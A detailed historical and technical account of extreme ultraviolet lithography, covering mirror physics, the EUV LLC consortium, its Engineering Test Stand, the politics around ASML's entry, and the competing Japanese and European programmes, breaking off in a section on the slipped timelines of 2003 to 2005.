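# How long EUV lithography took to create, and how fast it could be replicated

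## What an EUV machine does and what counts as being able to make one

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints computer chip patterns using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), close to the X-ray range. Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including processors for AI systems and new smartphones. Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, makes the machines. *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), a history that ASML published, reports that Hiroo Kinoshita projected the first EUV images in Japan in the mid-1980s and that the first product with EUV-printed chips, a Samsung phone, came out in 2019. The Netherlands blocks sales of the machines to Chinese firms on national security grounds (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*), and China is trying to build its own.

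How long a second builder would need depends a good deal on what "having EUV" means. Printing working chips with EUV light is much harder than making the light, and building dozens of reliable machines a year is harder still. These differences in difficulty come from how the machine works.

### How a scanner prints a pattern

A chip is a stack of patterned layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, the chipmaker deposits a film of material, coats it with photoresist (a light-sensitive chemical) and projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern. Reactive gases then etch away the material the resist leaves bare, and the chipmaker strips off the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a bare wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

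The scanner is the machine that projects the pattern. Light from a source enters the illuminator, a group of optics that shapes the beam and directs it at the mask. The mask, or reticle, carries the pattern of one layer, typically at four times its final size, and the projection optics shrink that pattern and focus it on the resist. The mask and wafer sit on separate stages that move in sync, so the beam sweeps across the pattern. The wafer stage then shifts and the sweep is repeated, in almost 100 places on each wafer. Each layer has to line up precisely with the one below, and ASML's *Mechanics and mechatronics* describes sensors that measure position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the size of a silicon atom.

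The finest line that a scanner can print follows from a formula known as the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 accounts for the rest of the process, such as the resist and how light falls on the mask. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

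Wavelength matters because it affects how widely the pattern on the mask spreads light. Lines that are closer together spread the light more, and if the optics miss the outer part of it, the lines blur into an even grey. Shorter wavelengths spread less, so optics of the same aperture can still catch the light from finer lines.

The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 248 or 193 nm. Its most refined form, immersion DUV, keeps a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. The water raises the aperture to 1.35; without it, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, a value above 1 was impossible. The standard EUV scanner manages only 0.33. With k1 at its limit of 0.25 in both cases, the formula gives:

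- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm
- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm

At the same k1, EUV lines are 3.5 times finer than immersion DUV lines. The wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the smaller aperture makes lines four times wider. Real processes stay above the k1 limit. ASML rates its standard EUV scanners at 13 nm, a k1 of about 0.32, while Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, assumes 0.27 for immersion DUV and arrives at 40 nm. EUV's practical advantage in a single exposure is therefore closer to threefold.

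Chipmakers can get below the immersion limit by multipatterning, which means printing one dense layer in several exposures or process steps. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that a chip at the 7 nm node takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. (A node is a generation of chip process, and the number in its name no longer refers to a real dimension.) A chipmaker without EUV can therefore still make such chips, but at greater cost and with more chances of a defect.

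### Mirrors, and the light they lose

A photon, or particle, of EUV light carries about 92 electronvolts of energy, against roughly 6.5 for the DUV light of an immersion scanner. That is far more than it takes to knock an electron out of an atom of nitrogen, oxygen or silicon, so air and glass both absorb EUV. The light therefore has to travel in a vacuum, and lenses would be nearly useless even if they were transparent. SPIE's *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Lithography*, an extract from H. J. Levinson's 2005 textbook, notes that every material has a refractive index close to 1 in this part of the spectrum, and so hardly bends the light. Ordinary mirrors fail for the same reason, since a surface reflects strongly only where the refractive index changes sharply.

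The solution is the multilayer mirror, a stack of thin films that alternate between two materials, usually molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between films reflects a very small part of the light and lets most of the rest through. If each pair of films is half a wavelength thick, light that reflects one pair deeper travels one extra wavelength, down and back. Its crests then line up with those of the first reflection, so the weak reflections add up. For light that strikes the mirror nearly head-on, this requirement (the Bragg condition) is roughly 2d = λ, where d is the thickness of one pair.

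Montcalm, Bajt and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California paired 2.8 nm of molybdenum with 4.1 nm of silicon (*Multilayer reflective coatings for extreme-ultraviolet lithography*, 1998). Each pair is therefore 6.9 nm thick (d), and 2d is 13.8 nm, slightly more than the wavelength because the refractive index inside the films is a little under 1. Forty pairs reflected 67.5% of the light. Each additional pair adds less reflectivity, because light that goes deep is absorbed before it can return. The theoretical maximum is 74%, and the record was 70.3% when van Gerven (2017) described the technology. Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova (2026) still give about 70% in *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography*.

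One such mirror would be tolerable, but a scanner needs many. Shintake counts four in the illuminator and six in the projection optics. The mask adds another reflection, because it too has to be a multilayer mirror, with the chip pattern in an absorbing layer on top. That makes eleven:

0.70¹¹ ≈ 0.02

About 2% of the light that enters the scanner reaches the wafer. Shintake's own calculation gives 1.3%, assuming each mirror reflects 65% of the light and leaving out the mask. Neither figure includes losses at the collector, the large mirror that gathers light inside the source.

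Small defects matter because the losses at each surface multiply. If every surface reflected 69% instead of 70%, the wafer would receive 15% less light; at 65% it would receive less than half as much. Better coatings offer limited improvement, since eleven surfaces at the theoretical maximum of 74% would still pass under 4% of the light.

This arithmetic explains why source power was such a persistent problem. Source power is the usable EUV light, in watts, that the source delivers to the scanner's optics. The source makes this light by hitting tin droplets with a laser until they turn into a glowing plasma. Resist needs a certain dose of light, so the stages must move slowly when the beam is weak, which lowers throughput, the number of wafers exposed per hour. Hofman reports that 250 watts allowed 125 wafers an hour. About 5 of those 250 watts reached the wafer, based on the 2% estimate.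 Shintake estimates that a machine draws about a megawatt of electricity to generate its EUV light.

More light also smooths the edges of printed lines. Each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so the same absorbed energy comes from one-fourteenth as many photons, and random variation in where they land leaves the edges ragged. Only a stronger source or fewer mirrors can supply more photons without slowing the machine. Sources have since passed 400 watts, according to Es'kin and colleagues, and ASML's newest standard model reached 220 wafers an hour in 2025.

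High reflectivity is also not enough. A molybdenum-silicon mirror reflects a band of wavelengths about half a nanometre wide, and if the bands of successive mirrors do not coincide, each mirror loses some of the light reflected by the one before. Montcalm and colleagues calculated that the peaks must agree to within 0.05 nm to keep 90% of the achievable throughput. This requires the thickness of the film pairs to match from mirror to mirror to within 0.025 nm, a fraction of the width of an atom. The curved surface under the films had to be accurate to 0.25 nm, and any fine roughness scatters light out of the beam. ASML says that if one of today's mirrors were enlarged to the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high.

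The mirrors also have to stay reflective. Montcalm and colleagues describe a problem that Underwood and colleagues first reported: a top layer of molybdenum left in air oxidises and picks up carbon, which lowers the mirror's reflectivity by 10 to 12 percentage points. A silicon top layer is more stable but still loses 4 or 5 points. Losing four points at each of eleven surfaces would nearly halve the light that gets through. Many materials also give off vapours in a vacuum. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, told Hofman that this limited which materials the engineers could use and affected how they had to handle and clean them.

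Dirt is worst at the collector, the mirror next to the exploding tin. Tin that settles on it reduces the light reaching the rest of the machine, and replacing it means stopping the machine. *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors* (2018) reported that the collector still accounted for a considerable part of the source's downtime allowance, and that lifetimes of more than a few months at full power remained an urgent goal. Collectors had lasted well earlier, but at lower power, so engineers had to make the source brighter while keeping the mirror clean. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that collectors now typically last well over a year, protected by a flow of gas that turns stray tin into compounds the machine can pump away.

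### The size of the thing

VerWey describes an EUV machine with 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables, 40,000 bolts and two kilometres of hosing. It weighs about 180 tonnes and ships in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Reuters' *The $250 million ASML ‘printer’ behind Nvidia’s chips* (2026) gives a lower weight of 150 tons and a price of $250 million. Es'kin and colleagues say a state-of-the-art EUV scanner costs more than €300 million, compared with about €50 million for an immersion scanner.

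VerWey also says that one EUV machine has 5,000 suppliers. ASML's report for 2025 gives 5,100 for the whole company, including its DUV business, so a single EUV machine may well have fewer. ASML makes only a small part of the machine itself, reportedly about 15%.

A scanner cannot print anything useful by itself. According to VerWey, a complete lithography system also needs masks and the equipment to make them, photoresist and the machines that process it, and instruments that measure the size and alignment of the printed features.

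### Six milestones

Reports of a new EUV machine can refer to very different stages of the work. Six milestones separate them:

| Milestone | What the builder has |
|---|---|
| EUV light | A source that emits at 13.5 nm, at any power |
| First image | Optics that print a pattern in resist with EUV light, however small or slow |
| Research machine | A complete scanner on which researchers can test masks, resists and exposures |
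| Pre-production machine | A scanner at a chipmaker, good enough to develop a manufacturing process but not to run one economically |
| Chips on sale | Commercial products that contain chips printed on the machine |
| Volume output | An industry that builds dozens of reliable scanners a year |

The physics is mostly settled by the third row. The remaining problems are largely throughput and availability, the share of time a machine is ready to expose wafers. VerWey argues that these determined whether EUV's rivals succeeded in the 1990s and 2000s, because a production tool had to make hundreds of exposures an hour for years, with as little downtime as possible, and technologies that could not were not economically viable, whatever their resolution.

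ASML's record shows that many years can separate the rows. The company had a working EUV machine in 2006, when it shipped its first prototypes to research centres in Belgium and New York State. It shipped the first pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, and the first phone with EUV-printed chips followed in 2019, 13 years after the prototypes, even though ASML already sold lithography machines. Customers needed some of that time to adapt masks, resists and design software to the new light; Benschop told Hofman that chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn to use the technology fully. ASML shipped its 100th EUV system in December 2020, and by 2025 it was shipping 48 a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*.

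The milestones don't specify whose parts are in the machine. For a country under export controls, a separate and stricter test is independent EUV capability, which means being able to build, supply and maintain production scanners without foreign machines, parts or services. The definition includes maintenance because a scanner needs replacement parts, such as collectors, for as long as it runs. An ASML manager told DHL that ASML's biggest supply-chain challenges begin once its machines are running in customers' plants.

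No country currently meets this standard. Even the Netherlands does not, because ASML buys its mirrors and lasers from Germany and the droplet generators for its light source from the United States. A country could sell EUV-printed chips made using imported components, then lose the ability to make more when a foreign part wore out.

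## 1981 to 2003: from the first images to the EUV LLC test machine

### The first images

EUV lithography grew out of work on telescopes and microscopes. VerWey writes that researchers in the United States began trying to form images with soft X-rays (then the name for a band of wavelengths that includes today's EUV) in 1981 with those instruments in mind, and that some of the earliest tests took place at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Until then, X-ray mirrors had worked only at glancing angles, so projecting a sharp, reduced picture was very hard. Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee changed this with multilayer mirrors that reflect light with wavelengths of 10 to 100 nm when it arrives nearly head-on. Hofman traces the mirror research further back, to Russia in the 1970s.

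According to Hecht's *Hiroo Kinoshita* (2023), Kinoshita came across Underwood and Barbee's paper while working at the Japanese telephone company NTT. NTT, like IBM, was already pursuing X-ray proximity lithography, which casts the shadow of a mask onto a wafer held just below it. That method needs no optics, but the shadow is about the same size as the mask, so the mask's lines have to be as fine as the chip's. Kinoshita wanted to use mirrors to project a smaller image of the mask. He began considering the idea in 1984, tried the new mirrors, and in 1986 presented the first images to the Japan Society of Applied Physics. VerWey quotes one recollection that the audience "seemed unwilling to believe" that anyone had made an image by bending X-rays. NTT preferred other kinds of lithography but let Kinoshita and about five colleagues carry on.

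At Bell Laboratories, the research arm of AT&T, Obert Wood and Bill Silfvast were trying to make soft X-rays from a sodium plasma. They found it easier to study the idea with a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that emits light. Its beam was weak, but they could tune it to the wavelength their mirrors reflected best. In 1986 Bell Labs researchers proposed to the US government that soft X-ray lasers and multilayer mirrors could make a practical lithography machine. The review was "extremely negative". The reviewers wrote that silicon circuits would never need features of 0.1 micron (100 nm). By 2001 the industry expected its ordinary lithography to reach that size and was looking for a way to print finer features.

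Andrew Hawryluk's group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, met similar disbelief. Hofman writes that a visiting professor asked in December 1987 whether the group could do anything useful with its work, and that Hawryluk returned from the Christmas break with a 30-page paper on lithography. When he presented it at a conference in 1988, the audience was so hostile that he vowed never to speak on the subject again. A week later William Brinkman of Bell Labs telephoned him, and went on to persuade the Department of Energy to fund research at Livermore and Sandia National Laboratories.

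With that support the work moved from single mirrors to small complete systems. Kinoshita published a paper in 1989 on the best wavelengths, masks and resists, and later presented a two-mirror system made with Tinsley Laboratories, a US firm that had worked on optics for the Hubble Space Telescope. In the early 1990s Sandia and Bell Labs demonstrated the first system that used a laser-produced plasma as its light source. In 1993 "extreme ultraviolet" replaced "X-ray" in the technology's name, at the suggestion of Rick Freeman, a Bell Labs manager. The new name made it sound like an extension of deep ultraviolet lithography, which worked, and avoided the association with X-ray proximity lithography, which was in trouble.

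### Intel's money and the end of federal funding

Funding grew in the early 1990s. DARPA, the US military's research agency, started an advanced lithography programme in 1991. When the programme ended 14 years later, DARPA estimated that it had cost $1 billion in total. In 1992 Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, approved $200 million for the company's own EUV research. Hecht also describes an argument at Intel over EUV, but does not date it. John Carruthers, the research director, had concluded that Intel's only workable option was to bet a billion dollars on an industry-wide EUV project. Grove pounded the table in anger, but Gordon Moore, Intel's co-founder, saw no alternative and Grove gave way.

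The Department of Energy funded a national EUV programme that began in 1994 and joined Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory with Bell Labs. It withdrew the money a few years later in wider budget cuts. This was bad timing, because the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography to be ready for volume manufacturing by 2005, and no candidate looked convincing. Intel provided "bridge funding" to keep the researchers together. Sandia National Laboratories' *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine* dates substantial Intel funding from 1996, so the 1992 approval probably did not lead to large payments to the laboratories straight away.

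Gwyn and Wurm (2008) write in *EUV LLC* that without the consortium Intel then founded, American EUV research would have stopped around 1997 and EUV would never have become an option for manufacturing. Chuck Gwyn managed that consortium, so this is a participant's judgment. The claim about American research is credible given the loss of federal money. The claim about EUV as a whole is harder to accept, since Kinoshita was still working in Japan and ASML started its own programme in 1997, though both would have had far less to build on.

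### EUV LLC

The consortium was a company, the Extreme Ultraviolet Limited Liability Company (EUV LLC). Chipmakers funded it, and it hired the laboratories. Intel, Motorola and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) were the founding members. Micron and the German chipmaker Infineon joined in early 2000, and IBM in 2001.

In March 1997, EUV LLC signed an agreement with Sandia, Livermore and Berkeley (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*). US law allows a federal laboratory to accept a company's money under such an agreement but forbids the government to fund the company. The chipmakers paid about $250 million over three years, which covered all of the laboratories' costs. New American members could join for a minimum of $5 million, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997). *Foreign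 Participation in US-Funded R&D* (Borrus, 1998) puts the private contribution at $225 million, about seven times the associated government funding, and says that roughly a third of the project's money was for companies that supplied tools and technology.

The three laboratories worked as one "Virtual National Laboratory", so that EUV LLC had a single partner to deal with. Sandia developed the light source, worked on resists and assembled the complete machine. Livermore contributed coatings, optical testing and ways to find defects. Berkeley measured mirrors and optics with its synchrotron, the Advanced Light Source. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Extreme Ultra Violet Lithography (EUVL) Milestone Celebration Background*, Sandia and Livermore each did 40 to 45% of the work, and Berkeley did the rest.

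In return for its money, Intel gained access to more than 100 laboratory researchers and, in VerWey's account, the rights to all intellectual property that the programme generated. The Department of Energy kept a royalty-free right to use the results for defence. It also kept march-in rights, which allowed it to require the owner of an invention to license it to others in exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to health or safety. Toolmakers would need separate licences for inventions that the laboratories had made earlier with federal money. EUV LLC's members planned to license toolmakers rather than build scanners themselves. They would then collect royalties on the machines and buy their own at a discount.

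The Department of Energy had its own reasons to agree. Physics Today's *Political Currents in EUV Technology* (1998) reported that the department saw the money as a way to save jobs at Sandia and Livermore after the end of the Cold War reduced the need for weapons research. Dunn's *The EUV-LLC and the systems integration question* added that faster chips would help the department simulate nuclear explosions once a treaty banned real tests.

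The plan left little time for unexpected problems. It allowed three years for research and at least three more to turn the results into a commercial tool, with a machine ready for chip factories "on the floor in 2004".

### Why EUV ranked fourth

The industry as a whole was less confident in EUV than Intel was. In 1997 SEMATECH, the American chipmakers' research consortium, convened a task force to evaluate the possible successors to DUV. The task force ranked EUV fourth, behind X-ray proximity lithography, electron projection and ion projection.

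The most likely explanation is that EUV still needed a new light source, new optics and coatings, new resists and new measuring tools, all at once. Proximity lithography needed no projection optics, and IBM and NTT had spent years on it. The two beam methods could focus electrons and ions with electric and magnetic fields, so they did not depend on mirrors that nobody knew how to make. EUV's backers also had not settled on a light source. Hecht writes that they began with six candidates and initially rated laser-produced tin plasma, the source that production scanners now use, last. EUV had also just lost its federal funding.

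A ranking by readiness is a poor guide to how far each method can eventually go, and the favourites ran into limits of their own. IBM and NTT found the mask problems of proximity lithography impossible to solve, and Canon announced in late 2000 that it would give up the method. Electron projection was slow, partly because electrons repel one another, so a stronger beam blurs. When ASML joined the EUV LLC programme in June 1999, it was also working on an electron-beam method with Applied Materials and Lucent and on ion beams in a European project (Photonics Online, *ASML Joins EUV-LLC Team*, 1999). In early 2001 ASML closed the electron-beam venture, citing low throughput and EUV's potential to serve several generations of chips.

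### Making the mirrors

The laboratories' hardest job was polishing. An ideal optical system delivers light to each image point with all its waves in step, and the wavefront error measures how far out of step they are. If a mirror has a bump of height h, light that hits it travels a distance shorter by 2h, down and back. Errors on separate mirrors are independent and add as the square root of their number, so for n mirrors:

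wavefront error ≈ 2h × √n

The laboratories' machine projected its image with four mirrors, so its total wavefront error was 4h, where h is each mirror's average departure from its ideal shape. A common rule of thumb in optics is that an image stays close to perfect if the wavefront error is below a fourteenth of the wavelength. At the laboratories' wavelength of 13.4 nm, this limit is 0.96 nm, so h can be at most 0.24 nm. The Livermore coating team gave a similar requirement, 0.25 nm, in 1998. Today's scanners have six projection mirrors, and by the same calculation each can depart from its ideal shape by only 0.2 nm on average.

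The width of the bumps matters as well as their height. Broad errors distort the image, and the finest roughness reduces how much light the mirror reflects. Ripples of intermediate width scatter light a short distance, so some of it lands in areas that should stay dark, an effect called flare. A polisher therefore has to control bumps of every width on a curved surface, and tools that smooth bumps of one width can easily make those of another worse.

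Livermore and its partners made two sets of mirrors to the same design. *First lithographic results from the extreme ultraviolet Engineering Test Stand* (Chapman, Ray-Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2001) reports measurements of the first set. Near the centre of the image, its broad errors came to 0.94 nm, which just met the rule of thumb. Finer ripples measured 1.79 nm, and the combined error was 2.02 nm. The team traced the ripples to how the mirrors were polished. The ripples caused severe flare, which reached 40% in a dark line one micron wide surrounded by bright areas.

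*Performance upgrades in the EUV Engineering Test Stand* (Tichenor, Replogle and colleagues, 2002) reported much better results for the second set, with a total error of 1.20 nm and flare of 17%. By the formula above, the average error per mirror had fallen from about 0.5 nm to 0.3 nm, still slightly above the target. Coating was almost no longer a problem, as uneven film thickness changed the shape of the worst mirror by only 0.04 nm.

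Mirrors this accurate are also difficult to measure and mount. The team measured the first set with both visible and EUV light, and the two results differed by 0.25 nm on average, as much as the whole error allowed for one mirror. Four mirrors can shift or tilt in 24 ways, and the engineers adjusted eight of them. The first set stayed well aligned. After nine months it had developed only a small distortion, which the engineers corrected by tilting one mirror by six millionths of a radian. The second set had an unexpected distortion across the field that these adjustments could not remove. The engineers postponed the repair to stay on schedule.

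These papers cover masks in less detail. The test machine's mask was a six-inch square of low-expansion glass covered by the multilayer and the absorber. A flaw buried in the multilayer would print on every chip, and inspectors who looked only at the absorber could miss it. One good mask was enough for an experiment, but chip factories would need a steady supply of masks with almost no such flaws.

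### What the engineering test stand printed

The laboratories assembled their machine, the Engineering Test Stand, at Sandia's site in Livermore and announced its completion in 2001. It was a complete scanner, with an aperture of 0.1. *System integration and performance of the EUV engineering test stand* gave its design resolution as 70 nm at a k1 of 0.52, which follows from the Rayleigh formula:

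0.52 × 13.4 nm / 0.1 ≈ 70 nm

The team printed 100 nm lines with the first set of mirrors. It produced the first images six months ahead of schedule and the first scanned images three weeks later. The largest fields were chip-sized, at 24 by 32.5 mm, nearly the 26 by 33 mm of a production scanner. Earlier experiments had exposed only small spots.

But the machine was extremely slow. A 40-watt laser fired at a jet of xenon gas to make the plasma, and only 0.11 milliwatts of EUV light reached each square centimetre of wafer. The team wanted 22.6 milliwatts, about 200 times as much. The beam was so weak that the wafer had to move at about 10 micrometres a second, and exposing a single 32.5 mm field took some 54 minutes. The test stand held eight-inch wafers, which have room for about 30 such fields, so exposing a whole wafer would have taken more than a day.

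Chapman and colleagues also found errors in the line widths. Isolated lines differed in width by about 40 nm from closely packed lines of the same nominal size, a large error for lines 100 nm wide. Dense horizontal lines were about 20 nm wider than vertical ones. The team's computer models reproduced the first error from the known faults of the mirrors, so better polishing should reduce it. The team suspected that vibration caused the second.

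Upgrades the following year removed some of these limits. TRW, an aerospace company, had built a 1,500-watt laser for the machine in three 500-watt units, and the team began with one of them. A stationary exposure now took about four seconds. The illuminated strip on the wafer was 1.5 mm wide, so if each point needs four seconds of light, the wafer can move at nearly 0.4 mm a second and a field takes about a minute and a half. By the same arithmetic, all three laser units together would have raised the printing speed to little more than 1 mm a second with the same resist. The limit was the amount of light, since the stages already tracked each other at the design speed of 10 mm a second, with 2 to 4 nm of jitter against a specification of 7 nm.

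While work on the test stand continued, the team first tried the better mirrors at Berkeley's synchrotron, where they printed dense 70 nm lines in spots a tenth of a millimetre wide. Lee (2002) reported dense features below 70 nm, made without the optical techniques that DUV needs for its finest lines. The quality at 70 nm was at least as good as the first set of mirrors had achieved at 100 nm.

Even at low power, the light gradually dirtied the mirrors. After 20 months the engineers removed one set from the illuminator and found that its reflectivity had dropped from 66% to between 48 and 56%, with the greatest loss where the light was strongest. A carbon film 20 to 30 nm thick had caused the loss, and an oxygen treatment removed it. Ethanol vapour in the chamber had prevented oxidation, the other expected damage. This was a good result for a research machine, but the mirrors had been in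 use for only 50 million laser pulses, a number that one of TRW's 500-watt units fired in a little over eight hours.

At the 2001 announcement, Gwyn said, "We have proven that EUV lithography works." This was a fair claim about imaging, but the test stand was still a research machine. It was the third of the six milestones, and it came 15 years after Kinoshita's first images and four years after EUV LLC signed its agreement. Much of the time before that agreement had gone into finding funding.

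### Who could use the results

EUV LLC needed toolmakers to turn its research into products, and the strongest ones were foreign. Schacht and McLoughlin put Nikon's share of the world market at 50%, Canon's at 29% and ASML's at 10%, with all American firms together below 10%. Borrus put ASML's share at about 20%. Government Executive's *Public-Private Chip Fight* (1997) reported that Intel invited all three foreign companies.

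Arthur Zafiropoulo, who ran the Californian toolmaker Ultratech Stepper, went to Washington in September 1997 to oppose the plan. He argued that foreign licensees would profit from research that US taxpayers had paid for, and would ultimately destroy the American lithography business. In October, four House Democrats sent Energy Secretary Federico Peña 23 questions. According to AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997), they objected to foreign companies' "unprecedented access" to defence laboratories and accused the Energy Department of rushing to save laboratory jobs. The department replied that foreign researchers would not enter the laboratories. Peña had already promised that licences would be open to all on equal terms, and that foreign firms would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. The Commerce Department hosted a forum on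 a possible all-American consortium of toolmakers.

The chipmakers were paying for the research and wanted scanners that arrived on time and worked, whichever country they came from. They also did not want to depend on a single supplier, and Silicon Valley Group (SVG), the strongest American candidate, had yet to show it could manufacture in quantity. Borrus, who co-directed a research group on the international economy at Berkeley, argued that admitting ASML alongside SVG would serve American interests better than keeping it out, because ASML had know-how the project needed and could help break Nikon and Canon's hold on the market. His condition was that ASML commit to making the resulting products in the United States.

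The agreement contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which required participants to use the results in support of American manufacturing. A Japanese company could have met this requirement by building a factory, as ASML later promised to do, but politics determined whether one could take part. Japan had been the American chip industry's main rival for a decade, and Nikon was already the market leader. Nikon withdrew in 1998 to avoid the political quarrel, Physics Today reported, and Canon did not take part either. EUV LLC licensed SVG and then Ultratech. VerWey quotes the consortium's former head, who later wrote that the US government would have prevented any licence to a Japanese toolmaker. By the same account, EUV LLC failed to see this early on, and so a competitive market in EUV machines never developed.

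ASML had a smaller market share and came from an allied country that both Japanese and American companies regarded as neutral ground. Intel pressed for its admission, and in 1999 EUV LLC let it in, over the objections of some US officials. VerWey lists the terms:

- ASML would build a factory in the United States comparable in scale to its Dutch one.
- American suppliers would provide 55% of the components in its commercial EUV machines.
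- ASML would share the EUV technology that came out of its European research programme.

Ernest Moniz, the energy undersecretary, described two further promises by ASML, according to a 1999 EE Times report quoted in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025). The company would set up an American research centre, and the American factory would supply all of its US sales. Moniz said ASML had agreed to this if EUV proved viable, which it did only much later.

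In October 2000 ASML agreed to buy its American rival, SVG, for $1.6 billion in shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews takeovers for risks to national security, investigated the deal for 45 days without clearing it. ASML announced in April that the decision would go to the president, who had 15 days to make it (*Presidential review required for approval of the merger*, 2001). Approval came in early May, on the condition that ASML try in good faith to sell Tinsley Laboratories or, failing that, run it under restrictions (Semiconductor Digest, 2001). Tinsley, the optics firm that had worked with Kinoshita, by then belonged to SVG. ASML sold it in December to SSG Precision Optronics, an American maker of optics for space.

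The purchase made ASML the world's largest lithography company and brought it a supplier that Intel had long relied on. It also left no American maker of leading-edge scanners, since Ultratech had mostly turned to cheaper machines with lower resolution. Zafiropoulo's prediction had come true within four years, though through a takeover rather than the competition he feared. Borrus had wanted ASML in the programme as a second supplier alongside SVG, but the takeover left only one.

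Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged the agreement better designed and managed than earlier ones of its kind, but thought it also showed how hard it is to balance political and economic goals. The outcome supports the second point, since the rules excluded the two largest toolmakers but did not keep the American toolmaker independent.

### The Japanese and European programmes

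Japan and Europe both started their own consortia in 1998. Unlike the US government after 1997, the Japanese government and the European Commission contributed money directly.

| | EUV LLC | ASET | EUCLIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | United States | Japan | Europe |
| Start | 1997 | 1998 | 1998 |
| Direction | Intel and other chipmakers | Kinoshita, by then at the Himeji Institute of Technology | ASML |
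| Participants | Chipmakers and three national laboratories | Ten chipmakers and two equipment suppliers | ASML, Zeiss, Oxford Instruments and research institutes |
| Main work | A complete test machine | Exposure system, masks and resists | Mirrors, coatings, vacuum stages and light sources |

ASET, the Association of Super-Advanced Electronics Technologies, had a nine-year plan to produce commercial machines in the mid-2000s. It could draw on Kinoshita's experience and on the companies that dominated lithography. But Canon had invested heavily in X-ray proximity lithography, and Nikon was pursuing electron projection alongside EUV. In 2002 ASET reported a prototype meant for chips at the 35 nm node, and Japan's industry ministry backed a further association, EUVA, in which Nikon and Canon led the work on optics and scanners. Still, by 2003 observers were describing Japan as trying to catch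 up. Japan was never entirely cut off from the American results, since ASET and EUV LLC had begun closer technical exchanges in 2001, but its toolmakers had no place inside the American programme while the laboratories were building the test stand.

EUCLIDES was small by comparison, but it was led by ASML, which intended to sell the machines. Europe also had some earlier work to start from. Fred Bijkerk had projected the first Dutch EUV images in 1990, and Zeiss, the German optics maker, hosted Europe's first EUV workshop in 1995. ASML combined Zeiss's optics with institutes that specialised in plasma physics, measurement and coatings, and left much of the work to them. Zeiss and the German institute Fraunhofer IWS made early breakthroughs in coatings in 2000. Jos Benschop presented the programme's first results that year, and in 2001 ASML assigned a small group to build a prototype.

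By then ASML could use both American and European research results. Its staff published the test stand's first printing results jointly with staff from Intel and the laboratories. No Japanese toolmaker had equivalent access, and this probably mattered more than the size of the European budget.

### What remained open in 2003

Expectations were high while the test stand was under construction. Diefendorff (2000) thought in *Extreme Lithography* that the laboratories had overcome many of the obstacles, and Sandia expected processors made with EUV in 2005 or 2006. By 2003 the evidence for the optics was strong. Polishers could make mirrors accurate to about 0.3 nm, and coaters could cover them without spoiling their shape. Stages could scan in vacuum to within a few nanometres. The test stand had printed chip-sized fields at 100 nm and, with its better mirrors, small spots at 70 nm.

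The evidence that EUV could work in manufacturing was far weaker. No source had come near the power a factory needs, or run long enough to show how its mirrors would age. The laboratories fueled their sources with xenon, which production machines would not use. The test stand's numerical aperture was 0.1, less than a third of the 0.33 in today's standard scanner, and wider apertures need larger mirrors and more of them. Suppliers could not yet make defect-free masks or protect masks in use. Resists did not yet combine fine resolution, smooth edges and enough sensitivity to work in a weak beam.

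EUV LLC ended in 2004, the year it had aimed to have a machine in a factory. That machine was still several years away. SEMATECH took over part of its work, particularly on masks, resists and the lifetime of optics. Some of the work on light sources stopped. The defence company Northrop Grumman had bought TRW, whose laser drove the test stand, and then left the field. In 2004 it gave its EUV intellectual property to the University of Central Florida.

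## 2001 to 2011: research machines, delays, and the exits of Canon and Nikon

By 2003 the three leading makers of lithography machines, ASML, Nikon and Canon, had all committed to EUV. Engineers from each company described their plans in *Progress report* (Harned, Roux and colleagues, 2003). Canon intended to finish a trial machine by the end of 2005 and a production machine in 2007. Nikon planned a test machine for 2006 and a production machine as early as 2008. ASML's engineers gave no dates, but Hofman quotes Jos Benschop as later admitting that he had once "naively" expected volume production in 2006.

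All of these dates slipped. ASML did not ship its first pre-production machine until 2010, and Canon had given up by 2009 and Nikon in 2011. Canon and Nikon had decades of experience in lithography and some government money, and were trying to build much the same machine as ASML. Their exits are therefore the closest thing on record to a test of whether a second builder can succeed.

### Unsolved problems and the pessimism of 2005

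The largest gap was in the light source. ASML's engineers wanted more than 100 watts, enough for over 100 wafers an hour, but the sources available in 2003 delivered 4 to 10 watts. Nikon's Akikazu Tanimoto thought source power still had to rise about a hundredfold.

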